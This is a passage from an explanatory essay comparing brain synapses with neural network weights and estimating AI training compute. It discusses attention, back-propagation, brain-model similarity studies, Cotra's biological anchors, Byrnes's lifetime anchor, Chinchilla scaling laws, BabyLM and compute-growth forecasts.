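It consults these records through attention, which McClelland, in *Capturing Intelligence in Brains and Machines*, a set of slides, presents as a major innovation in neural networks. For each token $i$, the model uses stored weights to compute three lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query with the key of every token $j$ up to that point:

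$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}} \qquad\qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists, and $q_i \cdot k_j$ means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The output is a weighted sum, much like the net input of a PDP unit. But the model computes $\alpha_{ij}$ from the text instead of storing it as a weight, so a different text gives different values. These temporary strengths are not included in the parameter count, though 10,000 tokens produce about 50 million of them for each set of queries and keys, and a large model has many such sets in every layer.

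The brain may also have temporary connection strengths. Sejnowski describes proposals by Christoph von der Malsburg and Francis Crick that synapses change strength for a fraction of a second to bind together the parts of a single thought. Such a synapse would have a temporary strength as well as a lasting one, and a simple count would miss the temporary one in brains too.

It's also unclear how many neurons the brain would need to compare one query with one key. Attention multiplies activations by each other, which a neuron that only adds up its inputs can't do. According to Sejnowski, a network of such neurons would need one neuron for each multiplication, so comparing a query and a key with 128 numbers each would take 128 neurons. If dendrites can multiply, one neuron might be enough.

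### Back-propagation and the brain's own learning

The way a network learns affects how much it can get out of each connection. Back-propagation gives every hidden unit its own error signal. If $\delta_i$ is the error signal at unit $i$ in the next layer, hidden unit $j$ receives

$$\delta_j = F'(net_j) \sum_i w_{ij}\, \delta_i$$

where $F'$ is the slope of the activation rule. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two output units through weights of 0.5 and 2. The first output should be higher, with an error of 0.2, and the second should be lower, with an error of −0.1. The sum is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the hidden unit should have been less active, even though one of its two outputs needed more.

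Back-propagation requires errors to travel back through the same weights that carried the signals forward. Synapses generally carry signals in one direction, so a brain using back-propagation would need a second set of connections for the errors, and it would have to keep each pair equal in strength while both changed. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that back-propagation does not fit the brain's anatomy and physiology for several reasons, particularly in the cortex.

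The cortex has many feedback connections, but Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues note in *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020) that the brain appears to use them for purposes other than backpropagation. They suggest that feedback slightly changes the activity of neurons, and that each synapse could use the difference to approximate its error signal. Other proposals include feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections. Nobody has confirmed that a living brain learns in any of these ways.

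Exact error signals greatly reduce the computation a large network needs to learn. Without them, one could change each weight slightly in turn, running the network again each time to see whether it did better. A network with a million weights would need a million runs to get the information that back-propagation gets from one forward and one backward pass. A brain whose error signals are only roughly right might need more synapses or more practice to learn the same thing.

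Lillicrap and colleagues expect the brain to come close to computing these signals. They argue that evolution would have favoured getting as near as possible, because learning with the signals works so well (quoted in Yuan, 2020, *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation, Offers Insights for Understanding Learning*). The argument is reasonable, but evolution can use only what cells are able to do, and the usefulness of these signals is not evidence that the brain has a mechanism for computing them.

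For years Hinton assumed that back-propagation was a crude substitute for some better learning rule in the brain. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he has more recently considered that back-propagation may be the better of the two. In interviews since 2023 he has reasoned that a language model has around a hundredth as many connections as a brain but can recall far more facts than any one person, so back-propagation may pack more knowledge into each connection.

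McClelland reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by comparing how much language people and models are exposed to. In the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's podcast *The Emergent Mind*, he estimates that a person would need 100,000 lifetimes to encounter as much language as a current model does in training. People therefore learn far more from each sentence, and he says nobody knows how the brain does it. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine in 2021 that brains learn better and faster than the best AI systems.

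You On AI Field Guide describes Hinton's idea as getting more out of the same amount of experience, which is hard to reconcile with McClelland's figure. The idea is compatible with that figure if it is read as a claim about connections. A model with a hundredth of the brain's connections and 100,000 times the language has 10 million times as much language per connection, so it has to compress what it learns. A brain has many synapses and little experience to store in them, so it can use synapses inefficiently if that helps it learn quickly.

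If that is what happens, the number of weights that can replace a synapse depends on the amount of training data. The comparison also leaves out everything that children see, hear and touch. In addition, recalling facts is only one kind of ability. A fair test of Hinton's idea would train two networks of the same size on the same data, one with back-propagation and one with the brain's learning rule, but nobody can run this test without knowing the brain's rule.

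### Fast and slow learning

In his slides, McClelland presents today's AI as a success for parallel distributed processing (PDP) because it uses the principles that he and his colleagues set out in the 1980s. But he thinks it lacks important features of the brain, and he gives the reversal curse as one example.

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a language model given further training on made-up facts, such as that a certain person had directed a certain film, could rarely recall them in the reverse order. When the training sentences put the name first, the model could give the description from the name in 50.0 per cent of tests, but never the name from the description. When the sentences put the description first, it could give the name from the description in 96.7 per cent of tests, and the description from the name in 0.1 per cent. A person who learned who had directed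 the film could usually name either one when given the other.

The models did not have this problem when the fact was in the text they were reading. McClelland takes that as a clue about what the models lack. People seem to rely on a fast-learning system in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, rather than storing a new fact directly in the connections of the neocortex.

McClelland and two colleagues had proposed a reason for this division in 1995. When many facts share the same weights, a change large enough to store a new fact at once also disturbs old ones. A network can avoid this by making small changes over many examples, but then it learns slowly. The brain can learn quickly and still keep old facts if the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and the cortex absorbs them gradually.

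Forming new memories of events depends on particular brain structures, not just on the brain's size. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides still have nearly all of their cortex. They keep much of what they knew and can hold a conversation, but they form almost no new memories of events. If AI models lack a comparable part, there is no reason to expect that adding more weights of the existing kind will provide one.

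Attention arguably gives models a fast system, since it lets them use a new fact as soon as it appears in their input. They lose the fact once that text is no longer in the input, unless they keep notes. In people, the fast system also passes information to the slow one, which can't happen in a model while its weights stay fixed.

McClelland's other example is two-way signaling. In the PDP model of word recognition, evidence for a letter supports a word, and the word also supports its letters. In today's AI, he says, signals only go forward through the layers. That is true when a language model computes a single token, but each token it writes becomes part of its next input, so its conclusions can influence its later steps.

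Loops also affect the count, because they let a network use the same connections repeatedly. Sejnowski estimated that neurons have time for 40 or more rounds of interaction in 200 milliseconds. A network that only runs forward could imitate this with 40 layers, but if each layer has its own weights, it needs 40 weights for every synapse in the loop. This suggests that a weight may do less than a synapse, although weight sharing and attention suggest that it does more.

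### Whether larger networks resemble the brain more

If networks become more capable by becoming more like brains, larger networks should resemble brains more closely. Researchers test this by showing the same pictures or sentences to a model and to an animal or person. They fit a formula that predicts the recorded brain activity from the activations of the model's units, then check its predictions on pictures or sentences not used in the fitting.

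The largest controlled study of this kind in vision is Gokce and Schrimpf's *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024). They trained over 600 networks to classify photographs, varying the networks' design and size and the number of training images. The standard designs range from about 5 million to about 300 million parameters, and some of the modified ones are much smaller. They compared the networks with electrode recordings from four areas of the monkey visual system, and tested separately whether the networks confused the same objects as primates do.

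On a scale where 1 is the best possible score, their fitted curves for resemblance to neurons and to behaviour are

$$S_{neural} = 0.48 - 0.55\,\tilde{C}^{-0.16} \qquad\qquad S_{behaviour} = 1 - 1.4\,\tilde{C}^{-0.06}$$

where $\tilde{C}$ is the training compute in units of $10^{13}$ FLOP. Raising the compute from $10^{19}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP increases the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.45, and no amount of compute takes it past 0.48. The behavioural score rises from 0.39 to 0.54 and keeps going. The curves may not hold far beyond the sizes tested, as Gokce and Schrimpf warn.

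Increasing only the size of the networks improved their resemblance to neurons less, with a ceiling of 0.44. The researchers estimate that, for the best resemblance, a tenfold increase in compute should go into about five times as much data and twice as many parameters. Resemblance also levelled off across 94 networks that others had already trained, some on far larger collections of images.

For language, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, compared eight models from the Pythia family with five sets of recordings from the human language network, a group of regions in the frontal and temporal lobes. The models had 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The researchers tested 34 saved versions of each model from different stages of training.

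Larger models have an unfair advantage in tests that use a model's units to predict brain activity. The biggest Pythia model represents each token with 4,096 numbers and the smallest with 128, and a formula with more numbers can fit brain activity better even if the model is no more like a brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore used 128 units from every model. With this control, a model's size did not reliably predict how closely it resembled the brain. In models of very different sizes, resemblance rose sharply after about 128 million tokens of training, peaked between 2 and 8 billion, and then levelled off or fell.

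The models' grasp of grammar developed early in training, along with their resemblance to the brain's language network, while their knowledge of the world and their reasoning kept improving until the end. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the language network mainly handles the structure of language and that other parts of the brain do the reasoning. If so, a larger model might still be growing more like those other parts, but the study did not test this.

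Other results on model size are mixed. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) found that similarity to brain activity increased with model size and was highest in a model with 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest Pythia model in the study. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion parameters matched larger ones, while those with about 1 billion did worse. A model may need to reach a certain size before it predicts brain activity well, but the evidence that further growth helps is weak.

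It is also unclear what the scores mean. Untrained models, whose weights are random, scored about half as high as trained ones, mainly because their design combines information from several words. In one data set, AlKhamissi and colleagues halved the trained models' raw scores just by holding back whole topics instead of random sentences. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that there is still no criterion for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

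The resemblance does not seem entirely accidental, though. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers altered models to predict brain activity poorly while trying to preserve their ability to model language. The altered models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models that kept the resemblance.

Even perfect predictions of brain recordings would not show that a model's weights correspond to synapses. Many of the language recordings come from brain scans, in which each measurement averages over a small cube of tissue. A cube two to three millimetres wide contains roughly 130,000 to 430,000 neurons at the density of the H01 sample. A model can predict that average without having anything that corresponds to individual neurons or synapses.

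### An analogy without an exchange rate

The analogy supports the idea that scale produces ability in networks of simple parts. Brains and language models both acquire abilities through changes in the connections between their parts, and more connections allow them to store more knowledge. The brain shows that a very large network can have general intelligence, and the same principles still work in artificial networks with a trillion weights.

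Neither the brain's anatomy nor the scores for its similarity to artificial networks show how many weights correspond to one synapse. If neurons work in tightly connected groups of 100, one weight could replace 10,000 synapses. If the brain relies on passing signals through the same synapses 40 times, it could take 40 weights to replace one synapse. A brain with $10^{14}$ synapses could therefore correspond to a network with anywhere from $10^{10}$ to $4 \times 10^{15}$ weights. Both ends of that range are extreme cases, and the right figure lies somewhere between them.

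Sejnowski compared PDP models to physicists' models of magnets, which represent a piece of iron as a grid of points that each affect only their nearest neighbours. A grid with a few thousand points can show how iron becomes magnetic as it cools, but physicists don't treat the number of points as an estimate of how many atoms a magnet needs.

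## From running a brain to training one: compute and data

Training a language model takes far more compute than running it. Kimi K2 needs about $6.4 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP to write a token. Moonshot AI trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, and in training each active weight takes about 6 FLOP per token: 2 to run the network forwards, 2 to send error signals back and 2 to work out how the weight should change. With 32 billion active weights, that comes to

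$$6 \times 3.2 \times 10^{10} \times 1.55 \times 10^{13} \approx 3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The finished model could write 50 tokens a second for 30,000 years with that much compute.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, estimates that an engineer's brain uses about 20 times as much compute growing up as it does in one year of adult work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had suggested that the same ratio for AI was several hundred million. The same estimate of running compute can therefore lead to estimates of training compute that differ by a factor of about ten million, depending on whether the machine learns like a person or like a language model.

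### A lifetime of computation

The best-known attempt to estimate training compute from running compute is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, by which she means roughly a system that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast. She made six estimates of the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 methods, each based on a biological quantity, and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be right.

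The simplest is the lifetime anchor. A person takes about 32 years, or a billion seconds, to grow from a baby into an adult at peak productivity. If the brain performs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, the total is

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

This was only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra thought it was far too low and raised the median a thousandfold. Machines seemed to need much more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens, about 100 lifetimes of non-stop reading, and AlphaStar played for about 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that a machine would have to acquire.

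She then reduced the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford, because if so little were enough, somebody would probably have built such a system by then. This raised the median to $10^{28}$ FLOP. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 per cent.

### Brain-sized networks and horizon length

Cotra gave most of the weight, 65 per cent, to three estimates that start from the size of the network and ask how much data it would need. They share one formula:

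$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the FLOP the network uses per second of experience, $P$ is its number of weights, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of separate learning examples it needs. She estimated from existing networks that $K$ is about 1,700 and $\alpha$ is about 0.8, so a network with ten times as many weights needs about six times as many examples.

She centred $F$ on $10^{16}$, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she expected artificial networks to be less efficient. To estimate $P$, she noted that typical networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per weight each time they run, and that running 0.1 to 10 times a second would roughly match human speech and reactions. Each weight would then use between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per second. She chose about 30, which gives $3 \times 10^{14}$ weights, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

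$H$ is the horizon length. Epoch AI describes it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets its answer after one word. A system that learns to run a company might have to wait years to find out whether a decision was good. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives

$$10^{16} \times 32 \times 1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{14})^{0.8} \approx 2 \times 10^{32} \text{ FLOP}$$

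Cotra's own median for short horizons is $10^{31}$. Single values don't reproduce her medians exactly, because she used a probability distribution for each input.

| Anchor | Main inputs | Median, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for $10^9$ seconds, then adjusted upwards | $10^{28}$ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | $3 \times 10^{14}$ weights; 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{31}$ FLOP | 20% |
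| Neural network, medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{14}$ weights; 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | $3 \times 10^{14}$ weights; 9 hours to 32 years | $10^{38}$ FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | $7.5 \times 10^{8}$ weights; 1 to 32 years | $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP | 10% |
| Evolution | $10^{25}$ FLOP/s for $10^{16}$ seconds | $10^{41}$ FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low. A later account by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, lists the weights for short and long horizons as 15 and 20 per cent, the reverse of those in her report.

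The three network estimates differ by a factor of ten million, entirely because they assume different horizons. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon is that a transformative system would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Animals evolved that ability over generations that each lasted months or years, so it may also take months or years to tell which of two systems learns better.

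She also gave several reasons why a shorter horizon might be enough. Human raters can judge an action before its consequences arrive, as adults do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. Long arguments consist of short steps, which a system could learn separately. OpenAI's program for the game Dota beat human players with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a game takes about 20 minutes. That was possible because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

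Mixing short and long tasks doesn't necessarily help much. If 1 per cent of the training examples last a year, the average is at least 3.7 days, however short the others are. In another of Cotra's calculations, the horizons range from one second to 32 years. A fixed share of the examples goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 per cent and 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent.

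Progress since then favours the shorter horizons, at least for software. Language models do much of their learning one token at a time, yet Claude Opus 4.6 completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback in training, not the length of task it can complete. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses task length instead when it argues that the short-horizon anchor must be wrong, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and we still don't have general AI. Nobody has yet trained a network of the size Cotra had in mind, which is another reason not to rule the anchor out.

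### The genome and evolution

The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to specify the strength of every synapse but enough to build a brain that can learn. Cotra's genome anchor keeps the brain-sized running compute and the long horizon but assumes only as many weights as the genome has bytes. A model with fewer weights needs fewer training examples, so the median estimate of training compute falls from $10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP.

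A network like this would use more than 10 million FLOP per weight per second, and she doubted that researchers could design one soon. She found the genome more useful as a rough guide to how much of an ordinary network's training needs long horizons. But she thought even this version should already have produced better results. Suppose a network with 3 billion weights, smaller than a mouse's brain, has to become as good as a person at learning new video games, with a horizon of one hour. Her formula for ordinary networks gives

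$$3{,}600 \times 10^{11} \times 1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{9})^{0.8} \approx 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

or about $200 million at 2020 prices, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. A mouse's genome is about as large as ours. With one example per byte of the genome, the cost would have been only two or three million dollars, and researchers had tried to build such systems without success.

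For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons, roughly $10^{16}$ seconds ago. She assumed that a typical ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose few thousand synapses might perform $10^4$ FLOP/s, and that about $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time:

$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

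*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives $10^{45}$ for this anchor, ten thousand times more than her report.

The figure would be an overestimate if engineers can search more efficiently than evolution, in which populations were as large as the food supply allowed and many capable animals died by bad luck before they could reproduce. On these numbers, AlphaStar's training took as much compute as a hundredth of a second of evolution, and AlphaStar can do far more than the first animals with neurons. On the other hand, the calculation includes only nervous systems. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in, which could take far more compute.

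### Five hundred lifetimes

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public compute estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, 500 times the unadjusted lifetime figure. The estimate has been in use since at least September 2025, when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) described Grok 4 as the largest model to date.

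Larger runs have probably taken place since then. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would put the largest models of mid-2026 at around $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Unofficial guesses for some of them are a little above $10^{27}$, but developers rarely publish the figures needed to check. Even the estimates for older closed models are uncertain. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4, about $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, as speculative.

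Training compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it much better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

So if the brain runs at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, spending a lifetime's worth of compute on current methods clearly does not produce a machine that can do everything an adult can. With Carlsmith's range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, a lifetime takes $10^{22}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP, and training Grok 4 still took between 5 and 50,000 times as much. A lifetime's compute would still be out of reach, at about $2 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, only if simulating each neuron really requires a deep network.

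Cotra's adjusted median of $10^{28}$ FLOP is 20 times the compute of Grok 4's training run, but it assumes the methods of 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites an estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Over five years that compounds to $3^5 = 243$, which makes Grok 4's effective compute about $1.2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in 2020 terms. If both that rate and the lifetime anchor are right, a transformative system should more likely than not have been possible by 2025. The world economy is not growing ten times as fast, which counts against the anchor, though Cotra never gave that anchor much weight.

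$10^{24}$ FLOP may still be enough for a better learning method. If the brain estimate is correct, a newborn's brain develops into an adult mind using about that much computation.

### Byrnes's case for the lifetime anchor

Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, defends a version of the lifetime anchor. He assumes that human intelligence depends mainly on a learning algorithm, that this algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, that people do not yet understand it but could, and that someone eventually will. He says he doesn't entirely believe these assumptions. If they hold, he thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that, within ten years of the discovery, industrial systems will be able to train transformative AI for less than $10 million per training run.

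Two of Cotra's main objections are much weaker under these assumptions. The amount of data that deep networks need is weak evidence of how much a different kind of algorithm would need. Companies have not already built such a system, but this is no evidence against it, since they could not have used an algorithm nobody knew.

Byrnes also rejects her thousandfold adjustment. Carlsmith's figure is already an estimate of what a computer would need to match the brain, so Byrnes thinks a further penalty for the inefficiency of human technology counts that inefficiency twice. His example is energy use. A computer performing $10^{15}$ FLOP/s at 5 billion FLOP per joule uses 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain. That figure already includes the computer's inefficiency, so it would be wrong to multiply it by another thousand because machines are generally less efficient than living things.

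He instead expects the correction to lower the estimate. Some circuits of neurons produce a regular rhythm by passing activity around in a loop. Simulating 30 such neurons takes a lot of arithmetic, but a programmer who understood their function could replace them with a single line of code for a sine wave. An algorithm rewritten for computer chips might therefore need much less than $10^{24}$ FLOP.

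A machine that learned at human speed would need 30 years of training. AlphaStar's training took 14 days for $10^{23}$ FLOP, so a human lifetime's worth of compute at the same rate would take 140 days, if the algorithm can run on many chips at once. One commenter replied that speed hardly matters, since thousands of copies could learn different things in parallel and pool the results, as AI systems already do. Byrnes thought this would work up to a point. One copy could read about trucks while another learned to bake, but multiplication has to be learned before exponents.

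Another commenter questioned the assumptions, which most of the argument depends on. Byrnes answered that he was only arguing for what would follow from them. That is fair, but it makes the lifetime figure less useful for forecasting. If he is right, compute has been sufficient for years and the date depends on when somebody discovers an algorithm, which nobody can predict by counting neurons or FLOP. The argument also depends on how much a newborn's brain already contains. Byrnes has argued elsewhere that the innate part of the learning system is simple enough for a small team to get right by trial and error. If it isn't, $10^{24}$ FLOP covers only the last stage of a much longer process.

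### Scaling laws

Researchers can measure how the performance of existing networks depends on size and data. They train many networks and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. The usual measure of performance is the loss, which falls as a model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 language models:

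$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The first term is the part of language that even a perfect model could not predict. The second is the loss from having too few weights, and the third is the loss from having too little text.

Training compute is about $6ND$, so developers with a fixed budget have to choose between a larger network and more text. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the loss formula gives 1.99. The team used about the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, which lowers the formula's result to 1.94. Chinchilla also did better on most other tests. The team found that weights and text should grow together, at about 20 tokens per weight. Earlier models had been too large for their data. GPT-3,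 with 175 billion weights, was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight, and Cotra's formula gives her brain-sized network only about two examples per weight.

If a language model had one weight for each of $10^{14}$ synapses, the Chinchilla ratio would require $2 \times 10^{15}$ tokens, and the training compute would be

$$6 \times 10^{14} \times 2 \times 10^{15} = 1.2 \times 10^{30} \text{ FLOP}$$

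This is 2,400 times the estimate for Grok 4 and over a million times the lifetime figure. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text is about $3 \times 10^{14}$ tokens, less than a sixth of what the model would need.

Developers no longer keep to 20 tokens per weight. That ratio gives the best model for a given training budget, but a company that serves millions of users also has to pay to run the model, and a smaller model with much more training is cheaper to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. For mixtures of experts, the ratio also depends on which weights are counted. Kimi K2 had about 480 tokens per active weight but only 15.5 per weight overall. Companies also now use a good deal of compute after this stage on reinforcement learning, in which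 a model attempts tasks and gets a score. The formula does not include this compute.

For a network with $10^{14}$ weights, these choices make an enormous difference:

| Share of weights active | Tokens per active weight | Tokens needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 (Chinchilla) | $2 \times 10^{15}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP |
| All | 1,900 (small Llama 3) | $1.9 \times 10^{17}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP |
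| 5% | 20 | $10^{14}$ | $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP |
| 5% | 480 (Kimi K2) | $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ | $7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP |

The third row's estimate is only six times Grok 4's training compute, but it is probably too low, because networks that use a small part of their weights at a time generally do best with more than 20 tokens per active weight. All four rows also extend the trend to a network a hundred times larger than the open models described earlier.

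The Chinchilla ratio could lead to a training-to-running ratio as large as Karnofsky's. Getting through $2 \times 10^{15}$ tokens at three tokens a second, about the speed of speech, would take 21 million years. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as running does, so training on them would use as much compute as 63 million years of talking. The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested that brains would do best with millions of years of learning, and get less only because people die first. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes doubts that this is most of the explanation. He thinks that the brain stores much less than such a long education would justify, that people's skills tend to level off with practice, and that the cortex probably doesn't follow the scaling laws of language models.

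### Learning from a child's share of words

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or less than 100 million by about age 12. A commenter on Byrnes's lifetime post estimated the total for a whole life, including reading and inner speech, at around a billion or less. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times what a child hears by about 12. McClelland's estimate of 100,000 lifetimes is similar. Cotra's figure of 100 lifetimes for GPT-3 is much lower because GPT-3 was trained on a fiftieth as much text and she assumed a person who reads every second for 32 years.

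The Chinchilla formula suggests that the brain's larger size explains little of the gap. Larger networks learn more from each token, but a network with $10^{14}$ weights would still need about 360 billion tokens to reach Chinchilla's loss, a quarter of what Chinchilla used. Constants from a 2024 re-analysis of the same data by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reduce this to about a seventh. With only a childhood's 130 million tokens, the original formula gives a loss of at least 3.9, however large the network is. A loss of 3.9 is equivalent to choosing the next token from about 50 equally likely options, compared with about 7 for Chinchilla.

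But the formula describes models that read each text about once and learn in the standard way, and this case is far outside its range. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition since 2023, tests how much better researchers can do. They train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, and much of the text is transcribed speech, children's books and subtitles.

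The best entry in the first round scored higher on the organisers' tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many of those tests are about grammar, such as telling which of two similar sentences is correct. Passing them requires little knowledge of the world, and a model that does well may still be unable to explain a recipe or hold a sensible conversation. Children seem to learn grammar from little input, and the competition shows that machines can too, but it is much weaker evidence that machines could learn everything else from the same number of words.

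In the second round, in 2024, the winning model learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Entries trained with more compute tended to score higher. Many had gone through the same text dozens of times, so they partly replaced data with compute. For 2025 the organisers limited entries to ten passes through the text and added a version in which a small model can learn from a larger one's feedback. New training objectives and network designs again produced the best results.

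Brains may also make up for hearing fewer words by doing more computation per word. At $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, a child's brain performs about $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 12 years, or about $4 \times 10^{15}$ for every word heard. Training Kimi K2 took about 15,000 times less computation per word. Most of what a child's brain does has nothing to do with language, but even 1 per cent of its computation would be about 150 times as much per word as Kimi K2's training used.

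### Whether evolution or the senses supply the rest

Some researchers think sensory experience makes up for the missing words. In the discussion of Byrnes's lifetime post, one commenter estimated that the eyes send the brain about $10^{16}$ bits by the age of 30, around ten times what he thought its synapses could hold. He also estimated that Chinchilla's training text contained about five times as many bits as the model could store. By these estimates, brains and language models get similar amounts of data for their size. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models have read.

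However, bits from the eyes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because each moment of vision is nearly the same as the one before. People who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason normally with far less sensory data. So vision can't be what makes human learning efficient, though hearing, touch and the ability to act on the world may matter. In the 2024 BabyLM round, entrants could train on images as well as text, and none of them beat the organisers' own models. This suggests that adding pictures doesn't help much with present methods, but captioned still images are very different from what a child experiences.

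Others credit evolution. Cotra thought hundreds of millions of generations of natural selection had probably tuned the brain's structure, its motivation and attention, and the way its synapses change, so that animals could learn quickly. Evolution can't have passed on much knowledge as synaptic strengths, because the genome holds only 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits. That is one bit for every 17,000 synapses, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

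Evolution could, however, pass on instructions for what to learn. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out much like an untrained network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies goals and rewards. For example, a baby with an inborn interest in faces and voices would spend its time on the most useful data without knowing anything about language in advance. If this is how evolution helps, researchers may be able to get much of the benefit by finding the right rewards, without repeating evolution's $10^{41}$ FLOP. But nobody has yet built a system that learns as much as a child does from a child's experience, so it is not known how long or complicated the instructions would have to be.

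## How forecasts based on brain scale have fared

Turning a brain estimate into a date takes three numbers: the compute $R$ needed to train the machine, the compute $C$ of the largest training run so far, and the factor $g$ by which that compute grows each year. The wait in years is then

$$t = \frac{\log(R/C)}{\log g}$$

The growth comes from higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson multiplies the three together to get effective compute:

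$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

Suppose that in one year developers double their spending, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP, and better algorithms halve the FLOP needed for a given result. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 2 = 5.6.

If general AI takes $10^{35}$ FLOP with 2020 methods, it needs twelve orders of magnitude more compute than the roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP OpenAI used to train GPT-3. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2020, closing that gap takes $12/\log_{10} 3.6 \approx 21.6$ years, until about 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, closing the gap takes 11.7 years, until about 2032.

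| FLOP required | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{32}$ | 2036 | 2029 |
| $10^{35}$ | 2042 | 2032 |
| $10^{38}$ | 2047 | 2035 |

At the faster rate, a requirement a thousand times higher delays the date by only three years, so uncertainty about how many FLOP it takes to match a synapse may matter little. But this holds only while growth continues at the same pace, and spending can't multiply every year for decades.

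### The dates

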